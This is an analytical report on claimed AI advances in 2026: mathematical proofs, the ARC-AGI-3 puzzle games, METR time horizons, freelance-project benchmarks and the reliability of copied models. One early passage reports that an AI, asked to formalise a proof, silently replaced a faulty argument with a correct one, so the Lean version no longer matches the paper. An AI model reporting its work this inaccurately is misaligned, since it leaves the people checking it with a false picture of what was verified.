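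The Lean version is much weaker evidence for the 166-page paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compared the Lean version with the paper and found that they contain different arguments. In one place the paper bounds a function using four extra derivatives, while the Lean version needs five. In another, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. An AI that has to produce valid Lean code can silently repair or replace a faulty argument. When the researchers gave GPT-6 Astra a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the wrong factorisation (x − 1)(x + 1)², it returned a correct Lean proof using the right one, (x − 1)²(x + 1).

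Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

Human understanding has advanced since September, when the mathematical physicist Gregory Eyink told Science News that he didn't think anyone had completely verified the proof (*AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*). By November Lei and Ren had written out their detailed version, which simplifies the original in places. They use the vortex's complete stress where OpenAI used only the leading part, and reconstruct the pressure once per round instead of repeatedly. Such changes would be hard to make without following the argument. Zheng (2026), in *Finite-time blowup of the Euler equation without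 forcing*, similarly writes out a detailed version of the Euler proof, expanding several steps. These accounts present OpenAI's arguments as valid, but other mathematicians still have to check the accounts.

Formal recognition will take longer. According to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, the Clay Institute requires publication in an approved outlet, at least two years of scrutiny, and broad acceptance by mathematicians. OpenAI says it doesn't intend to claim the prize.

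### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that most of the published results took an average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computation. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. A family may contain several proofs of one theorem or some of its consequences, so 722 is not the number of problems solved.

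Some of the claims would each be a major result if correct. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems, and an answer to a 1940s question about operator algebras. Another claimed result is that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, is the stronger statement that no zeros have real part above 1/2.

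Mathematicians found errors almost immediately. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) adds that OpenAI revised fourteen more, some to repair proofs and others to clarify conditions. These 17 manuscripts, 2.4% of the 722, are only the ones in which someone quickly found a problem. About 42% of the main results had a Lean version, so more than half depended on human checking.

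Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of OpenAI's results to be correct or repairable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (late November 2026). Press reports conflict on how much outside checking OpenAI obtained. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* says that an advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the breakthroughs, but IBTimes Australia reports that the group said the batch included solutions to hundreds of open questions and did not endorse the findings. Most of the headline claims are therefore neither established nor refuted.

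The model's success rate is also unclear from the release. Dividing 372 families by 4,000 problems gives about 9%, three times Astra's rate on the Erdős set. But OpenAI published only results it considered significant, and nobody outside the company knows how hard the 4,000 problems were. Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would let mathematicians see whether the successes are concentrated in neglected questions or spread evenly across hard ones.

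OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One extends the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little space a needle needs to point in every direction, from three dimensions to any number. Another would disprove the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which concerns the task of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a set of conditions on three variables each. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps, and the hypothesis says that any method needs at least 2^(cn) for some positive constant c. OpenAI claims to have an algorithm that beats every such bound when n is large, and has published a Lean proof. Two of the hypothesis's authors are examining it with another expert but stress that their participation doesn't certify the result, according to SMARTmania's *Umělá inteligence prý vyvrátila klíčovou hypotézu z roku 1999*.

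The third result concerns Yang–Mills theory, a framework in particle physics and the subject of another Millennium problem. OpenAI says its model has proved that the theory exists mathematically, but it is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists considers it. Hindustan Times reports that the committee wants to be convinced of the proof before releasing it. Until others can read the proof, the announcement is poor evidence of what the model can do.

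### Whether this is genius-level work

If genius level means solving stated problems that the best specialists could not, the Navier–Stokes result meets the standard. The question had been open for about 90 years, and Quanta Magazine calls the proof by far the most important yet from an AI, provided it survives further scrutiny. The complexity theory blog Computational Complexity called it "an incredible accomplishment" in *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026). By this standard, AI would have gone from the level of an average adult to genius level in three and a half to four and a half years, with most of the distance after olympiad gold covered in fourteen months.

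Michael Douglas, a mathematician at Harvard, told reporters that the release of the 722 manuscripts began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics, and he ranks it above the Navier–Stokes solution. The breadth of the manuscripts supports his view, since no living mathematician works at this level in number theory, operator algebras and computer science at once. But he made this judgement on the day of the release, before anyone could have checked more than a few manuscripts, and he has since joined the committee handling the Yang–Mills proof.

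The main objection is that people had already found the approach. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the Clay Institute's description of the problem, was thrilled by the solution but called Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa the heroes. While most specialists were looking for singularities with computer simulations, they built them by hand from an infinite series of ever finer layers. By 2023 they had constructed a singularity in a version of the Euler equations, though with a force that wasn't smooth. Tristan Buckmaster believes Martínez-Zoroa deserves a Fields Medal, the highest honour for mathematicians under 40. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had themselves used AI to solve a related problem shortly before OpenAI's announcement.

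A proof can be genius-level even if it depends on someone else's programme. Grigori Perelman solved the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem settled before 2026, with a method Richard Hamilton had developed over two decades, and few people doubt Perelman's genius. OpenAI's agents also seem to have contributed more than a last technical step. Lei and Ren contrast the layered constructions, in which each layer amplifies the next, with the Navier–Stokes proof, in which pulses supply the momentum missing from a collapsing vortex. The Euler proof is closer to the layered approach.

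A dispute about data makes it harder to say how much the agents did alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge had used OpenAI's models in their work, and they allege that the company gained access to their data and ideas. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, but can't rule out that anonymised data from their use helped improve its models. The rumour itself was also useful, because a problem is worth spending far more on once you know it can be solved.

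The comparison is also between thousands of agents and individual people. This objection is weaker for the October manuscripts if OpenAI is right that a single agent produced nearly every paper from a single prompt. Sutherland told Scientific American, as quoted by Engadget, that people should treat such claims as unverified until they can use the model and replicate the results. Replication would also show how often the model succeeds on repeated attempts at the same problem.

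Other critics think a proof that nobody understands is only part of a mathematician's work. Melissa Lee of Monash University writes in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that a senior colleague found the paper on one of his favourite problems unintelligible and, as an editor, would have thrown it away. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some of the manuscripts as AI garbage, though Hector Pasten, a mathematician in Chile, found that those he looked at cited other people's work better. Poor writing burdens other mathematicians, but a badly written paper can still contain good ideas. Lei and Ren, for example, found enough in the Navier–Stokes paper to write a readable account of it.

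The most serious gap is in choosing problems and building theories. Someone who solves a stated problem knows what would count as success. Martínez-Zoroa lacked that certainty when he developed his method in his 2021 dissertation, against the trend in his field. He had to judge which simpler equations were worth studying and which partial results would lead to further progress. In the Navier–Stokes project, the Clay Institute had stated the problem, and OpenAI's staff decided when to concentrate on it. None of the published results is a new theory that other mathematicians have adopted, although a few months would be too short for that even if the model had produced one.

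The October manuscripts may contain the first evidence about AI's ability to choose problems. Several mathematicians told Scientific American they suspect that the model, rather than anyone at OpenAI, came up with some of the questions, because these were so specific or so contrary to what experts believed. Infobae reports that OpenAI didn't answer when the magazine asked about this. If the mathematicians are right, the model can at least find questions that are new and answerable, but it might have posed thousands of dull ones for every good one.

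OpenAI could help settle this by publishing all 4,000 problems and stating who or what wrote each. Specialists could then rate the model's questions alongside questions from leading mathematicians without knowing which were which. Testing whether a model can build theories would take years, because the test is whether mathematicians start using the model's concepts to solve problems it never addressed.

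## Puzzles and long tasks on which strong systems fall below ordinary people

In March 2026, eight months after an AI model reached gold-medal level at the mathematical olympiad, the best models scored below 1% on a collection of puzzle games that many people learn within minutes. Results like this are the best evidence for the weak-start claim. Models also often fail at long software tasks and freelance work, but there they are being compared with skilled professionals rather than ordinary people.

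### A game without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a test of 135 such games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, they can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. The player knows that it is a game and that the goal is to win, but has to discover the rules, and even what counts as winning, by trying things out. In one game, the player has to work out that the grid is a maze with guards and moving patrols.

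The designers tried to ensure that book learning gives no advantage. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they require only ideas that nearly everybody has, such as that objects persist and that things fall or bounce. Each game has several levels. The first is so easy that a player can sometimes win it by luck, and later levels combine the rules learnt so far.

If the typical person who finishes a level needs h moves and the model needs a, the model earns

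level score = (h/a)²

with a small bonus if it beats h. A model that takes 40 moves where people take 20 gets 25%. An unfinished level earns nothing, and later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15.

### What "solvable by people" means

ARC Prize tested nearly 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. They had no special training, played each game only once, and earned $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session plus $5 per game they finished. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each candidate game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level.

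When ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, it means at least two people finished each one. An average person would finish far fewer. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that players of the 25 public games finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten testers finished the easiest game, but only two of 14 finished one of the hardest. If ten people tried a game that only one person in ten can finish, there would still be a 26% chance that at least two of them finished it, which is enough to pass.

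OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average tester scored 48%. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but this one is plausible given how many attempts failed. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that people also fell short of 100% on the previous version of the test. Two people had to solve each task, but the average success rate among those who tried was 75%.

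### Six months of scores

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score in March 2026, 0.50% on 55 games that ARC Prize does not publish. The next models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored 0.43% and 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. But Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. These scores are comparable because ARC Prize tested every model with the same minimal software for playing the games, which it calls the Standard harness.

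In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum user momom2 dismisses the original contrast between 100% and less than 1% as "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would produce it. momom2 objects that people get 100% by definition and that the squared formula heavily penalises anyone slower. The first objection is fair, since the average tester scored far below 100%. But the formula explains little of the models' failure. ARC Prize stops a model once it has used five times the typical number of moves, so squaring can reduce the score for a finished level by at most a factor of five. Without squaring, Opus 4.6 would have scored no more than about 2.5%.

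Memory made a much bigger difference. In the Standard harness, a model's private reasoning disappears after every move, and only its visible notes and a record of the game carry over. OpenAI found that once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, its oldest part disappeared too. A person under these conditions would have to work out the game again before every move, using only their own brief notes.

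ARC Prize also tested Astra with software it calls the Provider Adapter, which uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. The adapter preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and summarises older material when the history gets too long. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer moves than the typical person who finished the level. The run cost about $340 a game, while a human tester cost about $13 a game before bonuses.

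The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none". That is 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The lower score was therefore mostly due to Astra not retaining what it had worked out, and much less to how long it thought about each move.

The right score depends on the comparison. The Standard harness is fairer for ranking different companies' models, as ARC Prize argued in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Many reports nevertheless compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had played without the extra memory. For comparisons with people, the adapter is closer to the conditions of the human test, because the human testers could remember what they had just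 been thinking.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games in July with its memory preserved, and 13.3% without it. OpenAI estimated that the average tester scores about 48% on those games. By September, Astra was probably above the average tester even in the Standard harness, where it scored 62.7% on the unpublished games. Those games are harder for people than the public ones, so the average tester would presumably score below 48% on them.

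Practice may explain part of the rise. ARC Prize believes that developers had trained their models, deliberately or not, on huge numbers of puzzles like those in the first two versions of the test. When Google's Gemini 3 solved such puzzles, it used the test's own number codes for the colours, although nobody had given it those codes. Opus 5 scored 97.5% and 90.4% on these older versions but only 30% on the new one. Developers could also have generated practice games for ARC-AGI-3, which would have given Astra practice that the human testers lacked. Still, the testers presumably had some experience of video games, and ARC Prize deliberately made the unpublished games unlike the public ones.

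### How success falls with the length of a task

An ARC-AGI-3 game takes a person a few minutes, but most jobs involve much longer tasks. METR measures performance on these with the *time horizon*. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines a model's 50% horizon as the time people typically take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon may need only ten minutes for a task that takes a person two hours.

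To find the horizon, METR pays professionals to work on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it uses estimated times instead. Each model then gets six attempts at every task, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, the same S-shape used for the combined scale of people and models. The curve uses the logarithm of the task's length, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from four to eight, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

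Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, or 4 hours and 49 minutes, on METR's original tasks, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). Its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. These two points determine the whole curve, which gives the chance of success on a task of t minutes as

P(t) = 1/(1 + (t/289)^k)

At 289 minutes the chance of success is 50% for any value of k. For the chance at 27 minutes to be 80%, (27/289)^k must equal 1/4, so k = ln 4 / ln(289/27) ≈ 0.585. Since 2^0.585 is about 1.5, each doubling of a task's length reduces the odds of success by about a third.

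| Length of task for a professional | Chance that Opus 4.5 completes it |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 2 hours 15 minutes | 61% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 40 hours (beyond METR's tasks) | 22% |

For the eight-hour task, 480/289 is 1.66, and 1.66^0.585 is 1.35, so the chance is 1/2.35, or 43%. The model is therefore only slightly less likely to complete an eight-hour task than one of just under five hours. Its results on short tasks are less impressive, because it fails one 27-minute task in five. An employee who failed that often would probably not keep the job for long. If the model is given five different 27-minute tasks, and a failure on one doesn't affect the others, the chance that it completes all five is 0.8^5, or 33%.

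A single task of the same total length, 2 hours and 15 minutes, has a 61% chance of success. This is possible because a task's length only weakly predicts how difficult it is for a model. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model's 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mixture of tasks it can do and tasks it can't.

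These calculations treat the two horizons as exact, but METR's interval for the 289-minute estimate runs from under two hours to over 21 hours. The original task set had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more. The next version had 31, and METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 rose to 320 minutes, with an interval of about three to twelve hours. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

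The problem gets worse as models improve. To estimate a model's 50% horizon, METR needs many tasks that the model fails about half the time, but the best recent models succeed on nearly all of its tasks. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The choice of tasks also affects the results. METR's estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, when it switched to the newer task set.

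A short time horizon is weak evidence that a model is below the average person, because METR measures task length by how long skilled professionals take. They have about five years of relevant experience, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. An ordinary adult would usually fail a cybersecurity task that takes these professionals two hours, no matter how long they had. The professionals sometimes fail too, but the horizon doesn't reflect this because METR averages only the successful attempts when a task has any. On the other hand, METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and results that a computer can check. METR found that models did much worse when people judged the whole result instead.

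### Paid work on real projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 240 projects that professionals had already completed, most of them from freelancers on the platform Upwork. The projects include 3D models, floor plans, animated advertisements and data analysis, and somebody has to judge each one as a whole. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The model receives the client's instructions and files, and trained evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The model succeeds if a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equally good.

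The best model succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. By July 2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to the Dutch news article *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (Welingelichte Kringen, 2026).

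As with ARC-AGI-3, better software accounts for some of the improvement. For the July results, models had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work before submission. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models tested, because it costs more to run.

An average person might have scored below 2.5%. Nobody has given the projects to a sample of ordinary adults, but the freelancers had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork, and few people without training could design a ring in 3D software or turn a scanned land-registry plan into an accurate floor plan. A typical specialist might also score well below 100% in their own field, because a second freelancer would not always match the first.

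The index also doesn't show the drop in success on longer tasks that METR relies on. Models did about as well on projects that had taken people many hours as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better, so the Center for AI Safety decided not to calculate time horizons. Models can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but in July they still couldn't do some jobs that are quick for a skilled person, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game.

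Some failures would look odd coming from a human freelancer. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was untextured and malformed. The AI judge that the researchers built to assess the projects often missed such problems because it was bad at operating the software needed to inspect the files. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human judges passed 6.25%.

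Succeeding at these projects is still easier than doing a freelancer's whole job. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The index leaves out conversations with clients, and a project might be much harder if the client kept changing the instructions.

### Below average or uneven

One interpretation of these results is that the models of early 2026 were below average overall. ARC Prize's definition of AGI supports this, since it requires a system to be able to acquire any skill a human can, and as efficiently. If the ability to learn is what matters, success at olympiad mathematics partly reflects how much training a model has had, while an unfamiliar game shows what it can do without that help. *ARC-AGI-3* calls "jagged intelligence" an imprecise description because, it argues, a model's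 reasoning depends on its knowledge of the field and a person's doesn't. Opus 4.5 failed one half-hour task in five, which also fits the picture of a system that knows a lot but can't be trusted with ordinary work.

The alternative is that these systems are stronger in some abilities than in others. On that view, games chosen because people can solve them reveal one weakness, just as a chemistry exam reveals one strength. The four-ability comparison of people and models also suggests this, since it places models much further ahead in science than in abstract puzzles.

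The effect of memory supports the view that these systems' abilities are uneven. GPT-5.6 Sol nearly tripled its score on the public games when it could keep its reasoning, without any further training. Specially built software raised Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game, but left it at 0.0% in another game. A system that was simply a slow learner should have improved somewhat in both.

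AI capability also varies between kinds of work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the time horizon to areas such as self-driving and operating a computer. It found similar growth in other areas but very different levels, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. At a difference of two orders of magnitude, a model with a five-hour horizon in software would have a three-minute horizon somewhere else. The average of the two would be a poor measure of its ability in either area.

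There is some evidence that models nevertheless have a general level of ability. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to evaluate AI on more than 6,000 text-based work tasks, and collected over 60,000 evaluations. The researchers found that performance improved broadly and continuously, with little sign of sudden jumps on narrow groups of tasks. An average across tasks could therefore be meaningful for office work that consists of reading and writing. But the study included only tasks that language models can attempt, which leaves out many of the weaknesses that make their abilities uneven.

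The two readings also differ on what should happen once a model learns new games as well as people do. If the first is right and poor learning was the main thing holding models back, such a model should become at least average at almost every task. Astra now learns these games in fewer moves than most successful testers, yet clients would still reject about four in five of its freelance projects. The rejections are only limited evidence against the first reading, because an average person would presumably fail even more of these projects. A better test would use jobs that ordinary adults do well after a day's instruction, and would give people and models the same tools and time.

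Present evidence favors the uneven reading, but the weak-start claim still has some substance. Without help from special software, the best general models of March 2026 were far worse than ordinary people at learning unfamiliar games. ARC Prize released its first three games in July 2025, so researchers had about fourteen months to study this weakness before Astra probably overtook the average tester.

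## Copying one trained model and running it many times

Once a model has learned to win puzzle games or prove theorems, its developer can run it on a second computer by loading the same weights, without training it again. In this narrow sense, the copying claim is the easiest of the three to confirm. But "reliably copied" can also mean that every copy performs as well as the original did at its best, which depends on how often the original succeeded.

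### What a copy contains

A working AI system has weights, instructions, and a memory, such as the record of a task so far. It usually also has tools, such as a web browser or a program for running code. The lossless copying that Genewein and colleagues describe includes the memory, so an operator can save the system, restore it after a crash, pause it for a month, or start a hundred instances from the saved state. If the saved instance has spent a week learning a company's accounts, all hundred will start with that information, whereas a human expert may have to spend years training a successor.

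Copying only part of an AI system can make it much less capable. GPT-6 Astra did much worse at the ARC-AGI-3 games when its software didn't preserve its reasoning between moves, so someone who copied only the weights might get a much weaker system. Systems can also depend on things that can't be copied as files, such as equipment. For example, fifty copies of an agent that runs a laboratory's only electron microscope would have to share it.

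Hardware limits how many copies can run, but this limit is easing. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 in six years and under $1,000 in ten. However, more efficient algorithms account for about a threefold fall each year, and part of that probably reflects switching to newer, smaller models that match an older one's scores, which isn't copying. Better hardware alone, which they put at 1.5 times a year, would make an exact copy about 58 times cheaper to run in ten years.

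### Why identical models give different answers

At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software running the model then usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities. Two copies given the same question can therefore start their answers differently, and the start affects everything they write afterwards. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At temperature 0 the software always picks the most probable token, which is called *greedy decoding*, so two copies should give identical answers.

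In practice they often don't, because computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 1,000 + 0.8 rounds to 1,001. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can affect how they do such sums. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model picks. In an example from *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), rounding changes the next word from "eggs" to "butter".

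*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested greedy decoding with twelve combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size, and found that the outputs differed. Storing each number in 32 bits instead of 16 greatly reduced the differences. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) describes a fix with less overhead, which slows the model by less than 4% but only narrows the differences. According to *Stochastic CHAOS*, specially written low-level software can make the outputs bit-for-bit identical. The variation therefore comes from how operators run the model, and they can remove it if they accept the overhead.

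People running many copies of a model may not want to remove the randomness from its output, because randomness can improve results. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) had three models try to repair 500 real software faults, with ten runs for each combination of model, software and temperature. Automated tests decided whether a repair worked. DeepSWE fixed 31.4% of the faults with randomness (temperature 1) but only 20.4% without it (temperature 0). The larger Devstral-2 did about equally well at both settings.

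Even at temperature 0, DeepSWE's score ranged from 18.2% to 21.4% over the ten runs. Two runs on the same fault often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed different strategies. On simpler tasks, copies seem to differ more in details than in their overall plan. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) ran agents ten times on each of 19 tasks and scored how similar the runs were, with 1 meaning identical. The order of tool use scored 0.87, while details such as search queries and date formats scored 0.69.

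### Re-creation is slower and less exact

Anyone without the weights has to build another model that reaches the same level. The closest thing to a controlled test of this is to repeat a training run and change only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein, 2025) compared fifty runs, ten for each of five model sizes. Training went much the same way in all but a few outlier runs.

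Average scores seem easier to reproduce than particular abilities. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) describes three runs of a model with 3 billion weights. They averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 points over a range of tests, but their scores on a grammar test differed by up to 1.6 points. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports much larger differences between runs with different random seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, and these differences persisted when the runs used the same data order.

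Genius-level ability in one field is specific, so a second training run might not reproduce it even if the new model matched the old one on average. The experiments also used models that are tiny by current standards. Few developers would pay for a frontier training run twice just to compare the results.

A competitor who can question a strong model at length can skip some of the work of making one. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained smaller models on about 800,000 examples produced with its reasoning model R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), these beat the small models that DeepSeek had tried to train directly by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successes and failures. This doesn't mean that the smaller models matched R1.

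The best evidence on competing developers comes from *open-weight* models, whose makers publish the weights so that anyone with enough hardware can copy them. For each day from January to late May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the leading model at the time was not significantly better than it. The lag averaged four months, or six if the open model's estimated score must be strictly higher than that of the model it catches up with.

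The stricter figure seems more realistic. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, and at the recent pace of 14 points a year, the leading models take almost seven months to gain that much. Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5 (August 2025) but below Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025). Epoch AI warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests and that companies sometimes keep their best models unreleased, so the true gap may be larger.

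The lag also depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyberattack and defence skills in October 2026. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open models took over a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. DeepSeek-R1 came out only four months after o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, but didn't fully catch up with it. A developer with a genius-level system could therefore expect competitors to reach a similar overall level within months, though perhaps not in the same field.

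### The arithmetic of repeated runs

Let p be the chance that one run solves a given problem. If k runs are independent of one another, then

P(at least one run succeeds) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

P(all runs succeed) = p^k

If a model has a 30% chance of success on each run (p = 0.3), then across 10 independent runs (k = 10) it succeeds at least once with probability 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%. That is almost always enough for a task that needs only one success. The probability that all ten runs succeed is 0.3^10, or about one in 170,000, so the model is nearly useless for a task where every run has to succeed.

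These formulas apply to one problem at a time, while benchmarks report an average over many. A model that averages 30% might have a 30% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve 30% of the problems and never solve the rest. In the second case, any number of copies would still solve only 30% of the problems. Most models fall between these extremes, so an average score alone isn't enough to predict what a thousand copies would achieve.

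Researchers therefore run a model several times on every problem. They write *pass@k* for the share of problems that at least one of k runs solves, and *pass^k* for the share that all k runs solve. If there are more than k runs, they average over every way of choosing k of them. Suppose a model solves a problem in three of ten runs. Of the 252 ways to choose five runs, 231 include at least one success, so the problem's pass@5 is 231/252, or about 92%. Its pass^5 is zero because only three runs succeeded.

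The table compares measured results with what the formulas would give if a model had the same chance of success on every task. The results for DeepSWE and Devstral-2 are from Bjarnason and colleagues. Astra's are from *cua-speedrun* (2026), which tests how well and how fast models operate a computer.

| Model | One run | At least one of five: measured | At least one of five: equal chances | All five: measured | All five: equal chances |
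|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software faults | 34.4% | 52.9% | 87.9% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2, software faults | 63.5% | 76.2% | 99.4% | 49.1% | 10.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, computer use | 87.2% | 88.0% | over 99.9% | 84.0% | 50.4% |

DeepSWE is far from both extremes. It solves about 16% of the faults every time, fails on 47% every time, and has mixed results on the rest. Astra is close to the always-or-never case. It solved 42 of 50 tasks in all five runs and six in none. Five copies of Astra would therefore solve barely more of these tasks than one, but each copy would be almost as dependable as the original.

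### How far extra attempts can go

In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), Brown, Juravsky and colleagues gave models up to 10,000 independent attempts at each of a range of mathematics and programming problems, and up to 250 at each of a set of real software faults. One of DeepSeek's coding models fixed 15.9% of these faults with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time fixed 43% with one.

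Extra attempts could also save money. With five attempts per fault, the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% for $10.80 in total, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% with one attempt per fault, for $51.

But the gains slowed down quickly. If every fault had been equally hard for the DeepSeek model, twenty attempts would have fixed 97% of them. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved at least once, c, usually follows a curve of the form

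c ≈ exp(a · k^b)

where a and b are negative here. A curve through the model's results for 1 and 250 attempts has a ≈ −1.84 and b ≈ −0.21. If it continued to hold, reaching 80% would take about 24,000 attempts per fault. Models called Pythia solved no programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts, so repetition can't make up for an ability that is missing or extremely rare.

Newer agents are still inconsistent on difficult work. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted 107 planning and optimisation tasks three times each. It solved 47 at least once but only 14 all three times. Of the 34 hardest tasks, it solved 11 at least once but only one all three times.

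The average score can stay the same despite this variation. *ComponentBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 mini twice on 278 tasks that involved operating web pages. The model passed 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks had a different result in the second run, with equal numbers changing in each direction.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested whether consistency improves along with ability. They ran 15 models from early 2024 to mid-2026 five times on each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks, at temperature 0 where a model allowed it. If a model succeeds in a share p̂ of its runs on a task, the task's consistency score is

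(2p̂ − 1)²

A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. A model that always fails gets a perfect score, so the score is only meaningful alongside the success rate. The score also tends to be too high for unpredictable models when there are few runs. With five runs, a model that succeeds at random half the time has an expected score of 0.2 instead of zero.

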